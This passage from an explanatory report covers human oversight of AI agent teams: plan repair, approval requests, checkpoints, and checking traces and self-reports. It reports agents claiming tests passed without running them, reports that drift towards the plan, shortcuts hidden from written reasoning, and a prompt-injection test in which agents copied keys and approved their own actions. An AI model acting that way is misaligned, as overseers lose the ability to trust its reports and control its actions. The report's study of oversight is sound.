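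It also omits the simple option of having a stronger planner write a new plan. GPT-5-mini rarely wrote a faulty plan for the same questions, so when a plan from an old or weak planner has many interrelated errors, replacing it may take less work than repairing it.

### Whether the gap persists in newer models

Later studies of plan revision use newer models than GPT-4o, but they test different systems and kinds of change, so they do not show whether a current planner would still do badly with targeted feedback in AMBIPOM.

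The closest comparison is *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cancelled flights, hotels or attractions in accepted travel itineraries and tested three methods of repair. Full replanning used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. Local editing let a language model add, replace or delete individual items. Hierarchical repair, which used no language model, started with the failed part and widened its scope if that did not work. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model in the first two methods.

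| Method | Repaired after one cancellation | Repaired after two or three | Share of the itinerary kept (one / two or three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 96% | 93% | 65% / 57% |
| Local editing | 84% | 67% | 93% / 86% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96% | 89% | 93% / 87% |

When a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable, full replanning repaired 46 of 50 itineraries, while local editing repaired 19. The advantage of a wide scope therefore held with a newer model, especially for linked faults. But full replanning discarded over a third of the itinerary, a much greater loss than in AMBIPOM. The solver had no instruction to preserve anything. Yuan and colleagues warn that the methods also differed in their feedback and budgets, so scope alone may not explain the results.

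Hierarchical repair came close to full replanning while keeping most of the plan. *GraSP* (2026) also starts with local repair and replans more widely if that fails. It accepts a repair only if the graph has no loops, the inputs have the right types and earlier steps that already passed their checks stay unchanged. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 in two simulated environments, this approach outperformed a version that always replanned globally, according to the survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026). Both versions were allowed the same number of repair attempts but may not have used the same amount of computation. GraSP responds to failures at known steps, whereas an AMBIPOM user has to locate the fault.

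In *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), how much of its running program an agent could change made little difference to its success. Out of 585 tasks involving everyday apps, the agent succeeded on 414 when it continued the program, 413 when it changed only the inputs of the next action, and 416 when it replaced the rest of the program.

Stronger models also seem less sensitive to the format they edit in. *BPMN Assistant* (2025) tested 40 requests to edit business process diagrams, using either a simplified format or the diagram's raw code. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 50% of requests with the simplified format and 8% with the raw code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 85% with either. In *VCG-Bench* (2026), leading models given a diagram's complete structure scored between 0.89 and 0.94 at following instructions for small edits. This agrees with AMBIPOM's evidence that context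 matters and suggests that newer models can make good partial edits when they have that context.

Large structural changes remain harder. IBM's workflow system used small patches to protect the correct parts of a workflow. These patches fixed simple errors but worked less well on deeper structural ones, according to *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026). In *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models built workflows and revised them over several rounds of requests. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, produced a valid workflow 80% of the time and a correct result in 60% of test cases. Most models did worse with each round, which is a reason to combine related changes in one request.

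Unrequested changes also persist in newer models, at least in code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that leading models rewrote more of a nearly correct program than the repair required, and that telling them to preserve the original helped. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found less excess in changes to whole software projects, where 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than human developers did. It is therefore still worth telling the planner to leave other steps unchanged when requesting global feedback.

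### Choosing a request and a check

The recommendations below follow the benchmark's accuracy results where those exist. The evidence for splits is weaker because the benchmark measured only the structure of the plan.

| Kind of change | How to request it | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | Direct edit or targeted feedback | Reread the step and run it alone |
| Assign another agent | Direct edit | Confirm that the agent has the tools for the step |
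| Add a missing step | Global feedback that gives the neighbouring steps, the inputs and outputs, and any numbers from the question | Trace every input to its source, compare the other steps with a saved copy and run the new step |
| Merge consecutive steps | Auto-merge or targeted feedback | Confirm that the merged step produces everything later steps use |
| Merge parallel steps | Global feedback with step numbers | Run the merged step and recalculate its results |
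| Split a step into a sequence | Global or targeted feedback that says where to divide it | Confirm that each new step uses the previous one's output |
| Split a step into parallel ones | Global feedback, or targeted feedback with a fixed boundary | Count the branches, look for duplicates and confirm that every result reaches the next step |
| Repair several connected faults | Global feedback, or a new plan from a stronger planner | Reread the whole plan and run it one step at a time |
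| Make a small change that others must be able to audit | An edit sequence, if the tool offers one | Compare each edit with the request and run the affected steps |

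## Intervening while the agents are working

Even a well-repaired plan can go wrong when it runs. In the birthplace plan, for example, the search returns Toni Kukoč instead of Anthony Mason. A person who notices the wrong name as soon as step 1 finishes has to correct only that step, instead of rerunning steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 after noticing it at the end.

The ways of intervening during a run differ in how much attention they take and in what they can still prevent:

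| Way | What the person does | Attention it takes | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous run | Starts the run and reads the result | Almost none before the end | Only misuse of the final answer |
| Step by step | Reads each result, then starts the next step | Constant | A wrong result reaching later steps |
| Approving selected actions | Answers a request before certain actions | One interruption per request | The action in question |
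| Pausing and replanning | Stops the run and changes the remaining steps | Enough watching to notice a problem | Anything the agents have not yet done |
| Taking over a step | Does the step by hand | The work of the step itself | The agent's mistakes in that step |
| Rewinding | Returns the agents to an earlier point, changes a message and reruns | Reading back to find the error | A wrong final answer, but not effects outside the system |

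### Running a plan one step at a time

In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a plan is a list of steps inside a researcher's project document, and each step belongs either to the agent or to the user. The user can run the steps one at a time or all together, and can switch during the run. After each step, the user can open the result, such as a list of papers, and add or delete items before the next step uses it. If the user changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

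Sixteen researchers each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one in Cocoa and one in a chat window connected to the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues timed what they did in sessions of about 25 minutes:

| Share of the session | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading results | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Changing results or doing steps by hand | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Planning, or asking for new work | 21.5% | 17.4% |
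| Total | 70.3% | 74.6% |

People were active for about the same share of the time in Cocoa and in the chat window, but in Cocoa they spent less of that time reading and more of it making changes. They also found Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat), with no significant difference in ease of use. In this study, more control did not take more effort. People did not rate the results as more useful, and because the research questions were open-ended, there was no answer key to show whether the results were more accurate. The chat window had no editable plan, so Cocoa may have been easier to steer because people could see a plan, not because they could stop between steps.

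Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they ran and deleted about one in six of the items that a typical step returned. A continuous run would have postponed these corrections. Several people chose to run one step at a time because an error in an early step would waste all the later ones. Two preferred continuous runs because they could read one result while the agent produced the next, and could still go back if they found a fault. That works for literature searches, where going back takes only time and computing.

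Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most had given nearly every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. Over the week they kept more steps for themselves, such as developing an argument or reading a paper closely. When Cocoa reaches a step assigned to the user, it highlights the step and waits, so the user doesn't have to watch for the right moment to stop the agent.

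### Approving selected actions

Magentic-UI, built by Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft, decides for each action whether to ask the user. Its developers marked every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The user has to approve a file upload, which is always irreversible, while scrolling never is and goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate LLM decides whether to ask about each click. Users can also list the websites that the agents may visit without permission.

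The 12 people who tried the system disagreed about which actions should need approval. Six thought that adding an item to a shopping cart did not, while others were happy to get more requests than necessary. Those who discussed payments, emails and subscriptions wanted to be asked before the agent acted. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting a change to it. Four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting. A plain rejection blocks one action without telling the agent what to do instead, so the agent may try another way to reach the same goal.

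Mozannar and colleagues also attacked Magentic-UI in 24 scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agents. None of the attacks worked with the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions got the agents to copy private keys and to log into the system's own interface and approve their own actions. An approval button is therefore useful only if the agents cannot reach it. By default, Magentic-UI also runs the agents in isolated containers, with a browser that holds none of the user's passwords, which limits the damage when a person approves something they should have rejected.

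Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could remove most approval requests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions in which agents took 355,942 actions, about 61 per session. Only 1,148 of those actions (0.3%) matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Someone who approved only those would see about one request every five sessions. However, the list covers only a few kinds of command, and a system that sends messages or spends money would need a longer one.

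### Whether frequent approval adds control or only effort

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people may not like to admit this. However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider access to the computer, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

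Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues. Anthropic put the share at 97% when it argued for fewer manual approvals. Neither figure measures whether people are paying attention. If three requests in 100 are harmful, a careful reviewer who rejects exactly those three approves 97%, and so does a careless one who rejects three at random. Researchers have to know which requests were harmful to tell the two reviewers apart.

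An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, met that condition. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user wanted. Participants either decided whether to approve each action, had a model review the actions, or wrote standing rules in advance. The standing rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions, so reviewing each action added some control. But a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Participants who could write rules mostly chose "ask", which only postponed the decision to a moment when they were likely to say yes.

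By contrast, in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's earlier experiment, approving or correcting every action brought no benefit on its own, though it may have helped people who had edited the plan.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise it, the strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. People can also notice a problem without correcting it. One Magentic-UI user saw that an agent was collecting aquarium prices from an unofficial site and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust the result anyway.

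Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between perceived oversight, performed oversight, and effective oversight, which succeeds in fixing defects. Someone who answers 60 requests in an afternoon is certainly performing oversight and may feel in control, but how effective they are depends on how many harmful actions they stop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent can become less safe if it asks too often, because reviewers tire.

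Suppose, for illustration, that an agent proposes 100 actions, three of them dangerous. If the system asks about all 100, a tired reviewer might catch 40% of the dangerous ones, or 1.2 on average. Now suppose a filter passes on only ten requests and misses one of the three dangerous actions. A fresh reviewer who catches 80% of the other two stops 1.6 on average. With these catch rates, the filter is better as long as it passes on more than half of the dangerous actions. An attacker can also exploit fatigue by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* therefore recommends a limit on requests. The system then needs a rule for actions above the limit, and the safe rule for irreversible actions is to wait.

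Together, these studies suggest that each additional request adds effort, while control depends on whether the request concerns a real decision that the person can judge. A request to pay a named company meets that standard, but a request to run an unfamiliar command usually doesn't when it is the twentieth in an hour.

### Watching, redirecting and restarting

Between requests, a person can watch the run and stop it when something looks wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight: setting limits and instructions before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched, and most never chose to read the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not carry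 over to runs that last for hours. Twelve of the 17 also worked for the same company.

In the 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked. The two findings are compatible because a person can interrupt a run without watching all of it. Some developers in the interviews looked up only when a run took unusually long. This is a reasonable cue, because when Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on web tasks, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237 seconds. Most runs succeeded, though, so a slow one may still reach the right answer.

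A person who spots a mistake has to choose between correcting the agent and starting again. Two of the 17 developers described correction during a run as inefficient and unreliable. One said of a redirected agent that "it doesn't get back on track", so they preferred to stop it, improve the request and start over. This is weak evidence for a general preference, but other studies had similar findings. Ten of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI changed the plan while it ran, with mixed success, and one complained that the system seemed to have a fixed idea of what it wanted to do.

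Restarting discards the steps that went well, and the new run may fail somewhere else. This hardly matters for a two-minute task, but after two hours it is worth looking for a way to keep those steps.

Agents can also ask the user for help. Magentic-UI's planner may do this only after the other agents have failed. In the earlier test on 162 GAIA questions, the simulated user with a human-written solution raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, although the planner asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. A simulated user without the solution but with a stronger model, o4-mini, raised accuracy by about 12 points, and the planner asked it for help in 4.3% of the tasks.

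These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that a little help during a run greatly improves results. The knowledgeable user added about 35 correct answers but gave help in only about 16 tasks. Even if all 16 had turned from wrong to right, more than half of the gain must have come from comments on the plan or from the final answers that the simulated user supplied when the agents had none. With the stronger model, help during the run can explain at most seven of about 20 additional correct answers. However, the simulated users could speak only when the system consulted them, while a real person could have stepped in at any time.

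A person can also take over a step completely. Magentic-UI shows the user the agents' browser and hands over control as soon as the user clicks in it. People used this to correct mistakes, such as an agent choosing a Monday price when the request was for a weekend. They also used it to make a choice themselves or enter private information. Taking over a login step keeps the password out of the conversation, but the password may still reach the company that runs the model, because Magentic-UI sends that company screenshots of the browser, including whatever the user has typed.

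Five of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on the plan instead of the run, but usage data show that agents often depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents did not carry out an average of 27.7% of planned steps in the 2,646 coding sessions that had both a stated plan and a record of actions. The true share may be lower, because they used a model to extract the plans from the agents' messages and about a fifth of the steps it found were not actual planned steps.

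However, a departure from the plan is not necessarily a fault. When the agent had strayed from its plan, developers were no more likely to correct the code later (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.35). A supervisor who stops the run at every departure would often interrupt good work. A departure is more worrying if it skips a check or adds an action that affects something outside the task.

### Rewinding to an earlier message

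*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents *AGDebugger*, a tool for developers whose agents work by sending each other messages. It offers a middle way between redirecting the agents and restarting them. The tool saves every agent's state before delivering each message, so the developer can go back to any message, change its text and let the agents continue from there. It keeps the old version of the conversation beside the new one for comparison.

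The researchers tested it with a team of five agents that had failed two questions. One asked how many at-bats (turns at batting) a baseball player had in 1977, and the other asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from east to west. The failed runs contained 71 messages (6,368 words) and 90 messages (7,230 words). Six people first had 15 minutes per run to try to find out what had gone wrong. They read for about ten minutes before they changed anything. Finding the error took most of their attention, and being able to rewind did not shorten the reading.

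Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, for instance by telling the web agent to sort the table of players before reading the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

Only two of the eight reached the right answer, although participants rated the ability to rewind and edit at 4.9 out of 5. Both had edited a message near the start of the run. An agent's model processes the earlier conversation each time it replies, so a correction near the end has to outweigh dozens of messages that conflict with it. This may also be why redirecting an agent late in a run so often works poorly. Restarting, or rewinding far enough, removes the misleading messages.

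Two successes are too few to establish a rule, and they may be partly due to chance, because the same agents can give different answers on identical runs. Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating an edit several times to see whether it works. Some failures occurred because the web agent could do only one thing per instruction and some participants asked it for more, such as visiting three websites before replying. Participants had worked with LLMs before, so ordinary users would probably find it even harder to write a message that an agent can act on.

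### Actions that nobody can undo

AGDebugger returns the web agent to the page it was reading, but it cannot unsend an email the agent has sent. Every method that relies on correction comes too late for such actions, so the person has to act beforehand, or the system has to change the action into one that can be undone.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends the second approach wherever possible. An agent can save a draft instead of sending a message, move a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it, or do a dry run that shows what a command would change. The person is then under less pressure to review the action immediately. For other actions, the paper recommends matching the check to the possible harm. Ordinary browsing needs only a log and a check afterwards, while money transfers, deletions and messages to outsiders generally need a preview or explicit approval.

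Many practitioners already apply such limits, and some apply stricter ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it full control of the computer. Some 69% were less willing to allow deletion than other actions, but only 23% ruled it out. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the entire C drive, asks the agent why it wants to delete something and prefers to do any justified deletion by hand. This person also keeps backups, which make many deletions reversible.

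An action may also be reversible in principle but hard to undo in practice. A club can ask 60 members to return money it sent them by mistake, but it may not get all of it back. Disclosing a confidential file is worse, since nobody can make the recipient forget it. A supervisor should therefore consider what it would take to restore the earlier situation, including other people's time, and not only whether the software has an undo function.

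### One person and many agents

Magentic-UI can run several tasks at once, and many of its test users said they would want to use it this way. They handled three tasks together: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices. A red dot showed which task needed their input. Some found it easy to return to a task, while others had trouble working out what had happened while they were away. Two asked for a short summary of each task's status.

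The number of agents one person can follow depends on how often each agent needs attention and for how long. Suppose each works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of the person's time. During those 20 minutes the person can deal with five other agents, so six agents keep one person fully occupied. With 30 agents, dealing with each one once takes two hours, so each agent either waits more than an hour and a half between tasks or continues without review.

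*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that supervision at this scale becomes a matter of allocating attention. The person decides which agents to check closely and sets rules for when an agent must stop and ask. Those rules have to balance the delay from an interruption against the harm from an unreviewed action. The rules also depend on information that current tools don't always provide. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to see what a coding agent's subagents were doing or what instructions they had.

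Some work needs less human attention because a program can check the result. For example, one person directing dozens of agents that are writing a long mathematical proof in a computer-checkable form could not follow all of their work as it happens. The person would not need to do so to ensure the proof is correct, because a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. Writing a proof also doesn't involve sending money or deleting anyone's files. Most plans have no program that can check the whole result, but a supervisor of many agents can still use programs for the checks they can do and keep human attention for the rest.

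### Placing three checkpoints in a ten-step plan

At a checkpoint, the run stops until a person has looked at something. Salerno and colleagues report that, in a study by Zhou and others, 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. When deciding where to put checkpoints, it helps to consider whether the next action can be undone, how many later steps depend on a result, and how easily a person can check that result.

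Suppose a club charged 60 members £50 last year when the correct fee was £40. The treasurer asks a team of agents to find out who overpaid, refund them and write to them. The plan and the checking times are invented:

| Step | Task | Uses steps | Later steps that depend on it | Can it be undone? | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find last year's fee for each type of membership | – | 8 | Yes | 1 minute |
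| 2 | Match 300 payments to members | – | 8 | Yes | 30 minutes |
| 3 | Calculate each refund | 1, 2 | 7 | Yes | 10 minutes |
| 4 | Look up the bank details of members owed money | 3 | 5 | Yes | 15 minutes |
| 5 | Prepare the transfers | 3, 4 | 4 | Yes | 3 minutes |
| 6 | Send the transfers | 5 | 3 | No | – |
| 7 | Draft an email to each member | 3 | 2 | Yes | 2 minutes |
| 8 | Send the emails | 6, 7 | 1 | No | – |
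| 9 | Update the club's accounts | 6 | 1 | Yes, from a saved copy | 5 minutes |
| 10 | Write a summary for the committee | 8, 9 | 0 | Yes | 1 minute |

The best place for an early checkpoint is after step 1, because eight later steps depend on the fees and comparing four fees with the club's price list takes a minute. Suppose the agent has found an older fee of £35. If the treasurer notices it here, only step 1 has to run again. If nobody notices before the club pays, each member receives £15 instead of £10, and the club pays out £900 instead of £600 and then has to ask 60 people to return £5 each.

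The next checkpoint belongs between steps 5 and 6, because nobody can recall the transfers once the bank has sent them. The treasurer compares the number of payees and the total with what they expect, and looks at the largest payments. This check would reveal a member who appears twice, because there would be 61 payees. It would reveal the wrong fee only if the treasurer already knew the total should be £600, so it can't replace the check after step 1.

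The last checkpoint goes before step 8, because a wrong email does less damage than a wrong payment but is just as hard to take back. The treasurer reads two of the drafts, confirms that there are 60 recipients and checks that the amounts match the transfers.

Step 2 has as many dependent steps as step 1, but checking it properly by hand would take half an hour. A program can count the payments that match no member or more than one, and the treasurer can look at those few cases. Step 4 is also slow to check, so a program should compare every account number with the club's records before the transfers go out.

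The three checkpoints take about six minutes. If the system instead asked the treasurer to approve every transfer and email, the 120 requests would take 20 minutes at ten seconds each. Each request would show a single £15 refund that looks plausible on its own. Someone who sees the whole batch is more likely to notice a wrong total or a repeated name.

The approval before step 6 should apply only to the exact list of transfers that the treasurer saw. If an agent changes an amount or an account number afterwards, the system should require a new approval. A program can enforce this by comparing the approved list with the current one. The agents can draft the emails in step 7 while the transfers wait for the treasurer, because that step needs only the refunds from step 3.

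## Checking what the agents did from traces and reports

Someone who comes back to a finished run has the answer, a trace and usually a self-report, the agent's closing summary of its work. They may overlook an error that is visible in the trace, or the trace and the report may not match what the agents did. A better display can help people notice visible errors, but it cannot correct an inaccurate record.

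### How often people find an error in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents. All the agent runs came from Magentic-UI.

In the first study, people carried out the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier, apparently in the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues reported on. Among attempts that did not hit the time limit or a technical fault, the person and the agents together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9, the recipe list in 5 of 10 and the aquarium price in 10 of 12. In six aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three got the right total.

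Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Several opened them only if the final answer looked wrong, which does not help catch answers that are wrong but plausible.

The second study tried shorter displays. Participants saw finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct, with the full trace still available beside the display. The researchers prepared three displays by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
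- The citation summary was a short written justification of the answer, also with links.
- The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 |
| Citation summary | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 |
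| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. On some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement.)

The flowchart showed the most of the agent's process, and people caught the fewest errors with it. However, each display came with its own three tasks, so harder tasks may explain some of the gap. People also spent over two minutes longer per answer with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. They may have caught more errors with it because they read more closely.

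For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a symbol showing whether it was met, unknown or contradicted, and clicking it led to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Two answers in each set were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap between two averages in units of the spread of individual scores:

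*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the standard deviation and *J* is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people who correctly caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives about −0.67, which the correction brings to −0.65.

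| | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | – |
| Seconds per judgement | 233 | 221 | −0.29 |
| Seconds when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

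The published averages imply that people caught the same number of errors with both displays. The whole gain in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people rejected when they had only the ordinary trace.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubts were a useful guide to what to recheck. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. This finding is based on only 11 missed errors per display, and the 95% interval for the 0.85 estimate is 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the gain in speed includes zero.

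The tick marks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers filled them in from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick that looked like an independent check.

### When a sensible process leads to a wrong answer

These results raise the objection that process-level supervision can give people a reason to accept a wrong answer, one they wouldn't have if they saw only the answer. In the second study, half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". People also trust plausible plans before a run, and developers judge the work by its plan afterwards. In the aquarium task, a flowchart can show that the agent looked up the prices and multiplied them, without showing that one price was a guess.

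*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a display that draws a coding agent's actions as a branching graph, marks failed actions in red and links each action to its full record. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real traces, five using the graph and five using the plain text log. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. The researchers swapped the formats between two groups so that every question was tested in both formats.

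People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the graph and 76% with the log. They took 44 seconds per question with the graph and 100 with the log.

Such a display helped an expert user in one of the researchers' later sessions. The user asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the result as a web page, but the agent didn't produce the page. The graph had three red marks. The first was a search that had hit a usage limit, which did no harm because the later searches worked. The other two showed the user that the agent had no tool for writing files.

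But the multiple-choice questions showed people what to look for, and none covered whether a final answer was right. A red mark also appears only when a tool reports a failure. In the birthplace plan, a search that returns Toni Kukoč instead of Anthony Mason reports no failure, so its step would look normal. VibeTrace is therefore good evidence that a graph helps people explain a failure they already know about, but weak evidence that it helps them notice one.

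### How much of the work a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied how accurate the records of an agent's work are. In their 5,851 coding sessions, they compared the agent's stated plan, its self-report and the log of its tool calls by sorting the contents of each into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. The log is the most reliable of the three because the software running the agent writes it automatically.

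Two of their measures describe how much a report leaves out:

- Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 0.906, so reports covered about one action in eleven.
- Recoverability is how well a reader can reconstruct the log from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers scored the list against the log using F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The average was 0.20, or roughly a fifth of the log.

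Both figures mainly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, each of which could match only one action. Four accurate claims would cover 7% of 59 actions and have an F1 score of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13, close to the actual median of 0.14. A low score is therefore not a sign that an agent hid anything, but it does mean that the report cannot replace the log. A sparse report is also a weak warning sign, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code.

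The next two measures test whether reports drift towards the plan. Let *P*, *L* and *R* be the sequences of actions in the plan, the log and the report. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of actions that two records share in the same order, allowing for gaps.

Divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

Repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 when it carried out none. Repair is positive when the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file once and edits it twice. Divergence is one third because the agent skipped one of the three planned steps. If it then reports that it carried out the plan, listing all three steps, the report matches three planned actions but only two logged ones, so repair is also one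 third.

In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work. The repair score, which ranges from −1 to 1, rose by 0.77 as divergence went from 0 to 1.

Part of that rise follows from the definition. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so it also contains everything the report shares with the plan, and repair cannot be positive. This does not explain the positive scores at high divergence. The data cannot show why those occur, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that agents intend to mislead.

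### Claims that the log does not support

The researchers used language models for some of the reading in this study, so they checked two of those steps by hand. The step that extracted plans from the agents' messages had an F1 of 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75 they had set in advance.

The model failed to judge reliably whether the log supported a claim. On a sample of 99 claims, it agreed with a human coder only 56% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model was much too lenient, accepting 67% of the claims while the human accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. The human figure is not an overall rate either, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle. The model's leniency is still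 a reason for caution when using one model to check another's report.

Some of the unsupported claims were serious. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files without running them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only looked at the results of earlier automated checks. About a third of all claims in the reports described outcomes, such as a fixed bug. To check an outcome claim, a supervisor has to find the logged action that tested it.

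The trace a user sees may also be less reliable than a log of tool calls, because it can include the agent's own descriptions. In the pizza task, one participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. When an action changes something outside the system, checking the cart, the sent messages or the bank statement is safer than relying on any description of the action.

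Written reasoning has similar gaps. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

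A supervisor who searches an agent's reasoning for admissions of problems will find some faults, but finding none is weak evidence that the run was sound. The log is a better place to look for obstacles. For example, an attempt to open a missing file normally leaves a failed tool call in the log, even if the agent never mentions it.

### Finding the agent and the step that failed

When several agents share a task, an error can start in one agent's work and become visible only in another's. Failure attribution means identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error that played a decisive part in the failure.

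*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reported the first results on the Who&When benchmark, where the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of failed runs and the right step in 14.2%. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested newer methods on the benchmark's 184 failed runs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, their own method named the right agent in 69.6% of runs and the right step in 46.2%. Step accuracy has roughly tripled, though the comparison is inexact because the models and set-ups differ. It is still below half, even though the model received the correct answer to each task, which a supervisor rarely has.

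Longer runs are harder. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, with no answers supplied, the method found the exact step in at most 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%.

CoLFA works backwards from the final result. It looks for earlier steps that handed over work or contain the same distinctive names and numbers, then gives the model detailed records of those steps and a brief overview of the rest. Models, like people, apparently do worse with an unsorted trace. When Luo and colleagues instead supplied the full text of every step, accuracy on LongRCA fell from 23.6% to 19.3% and the model processed 2.3 times as many tokens.

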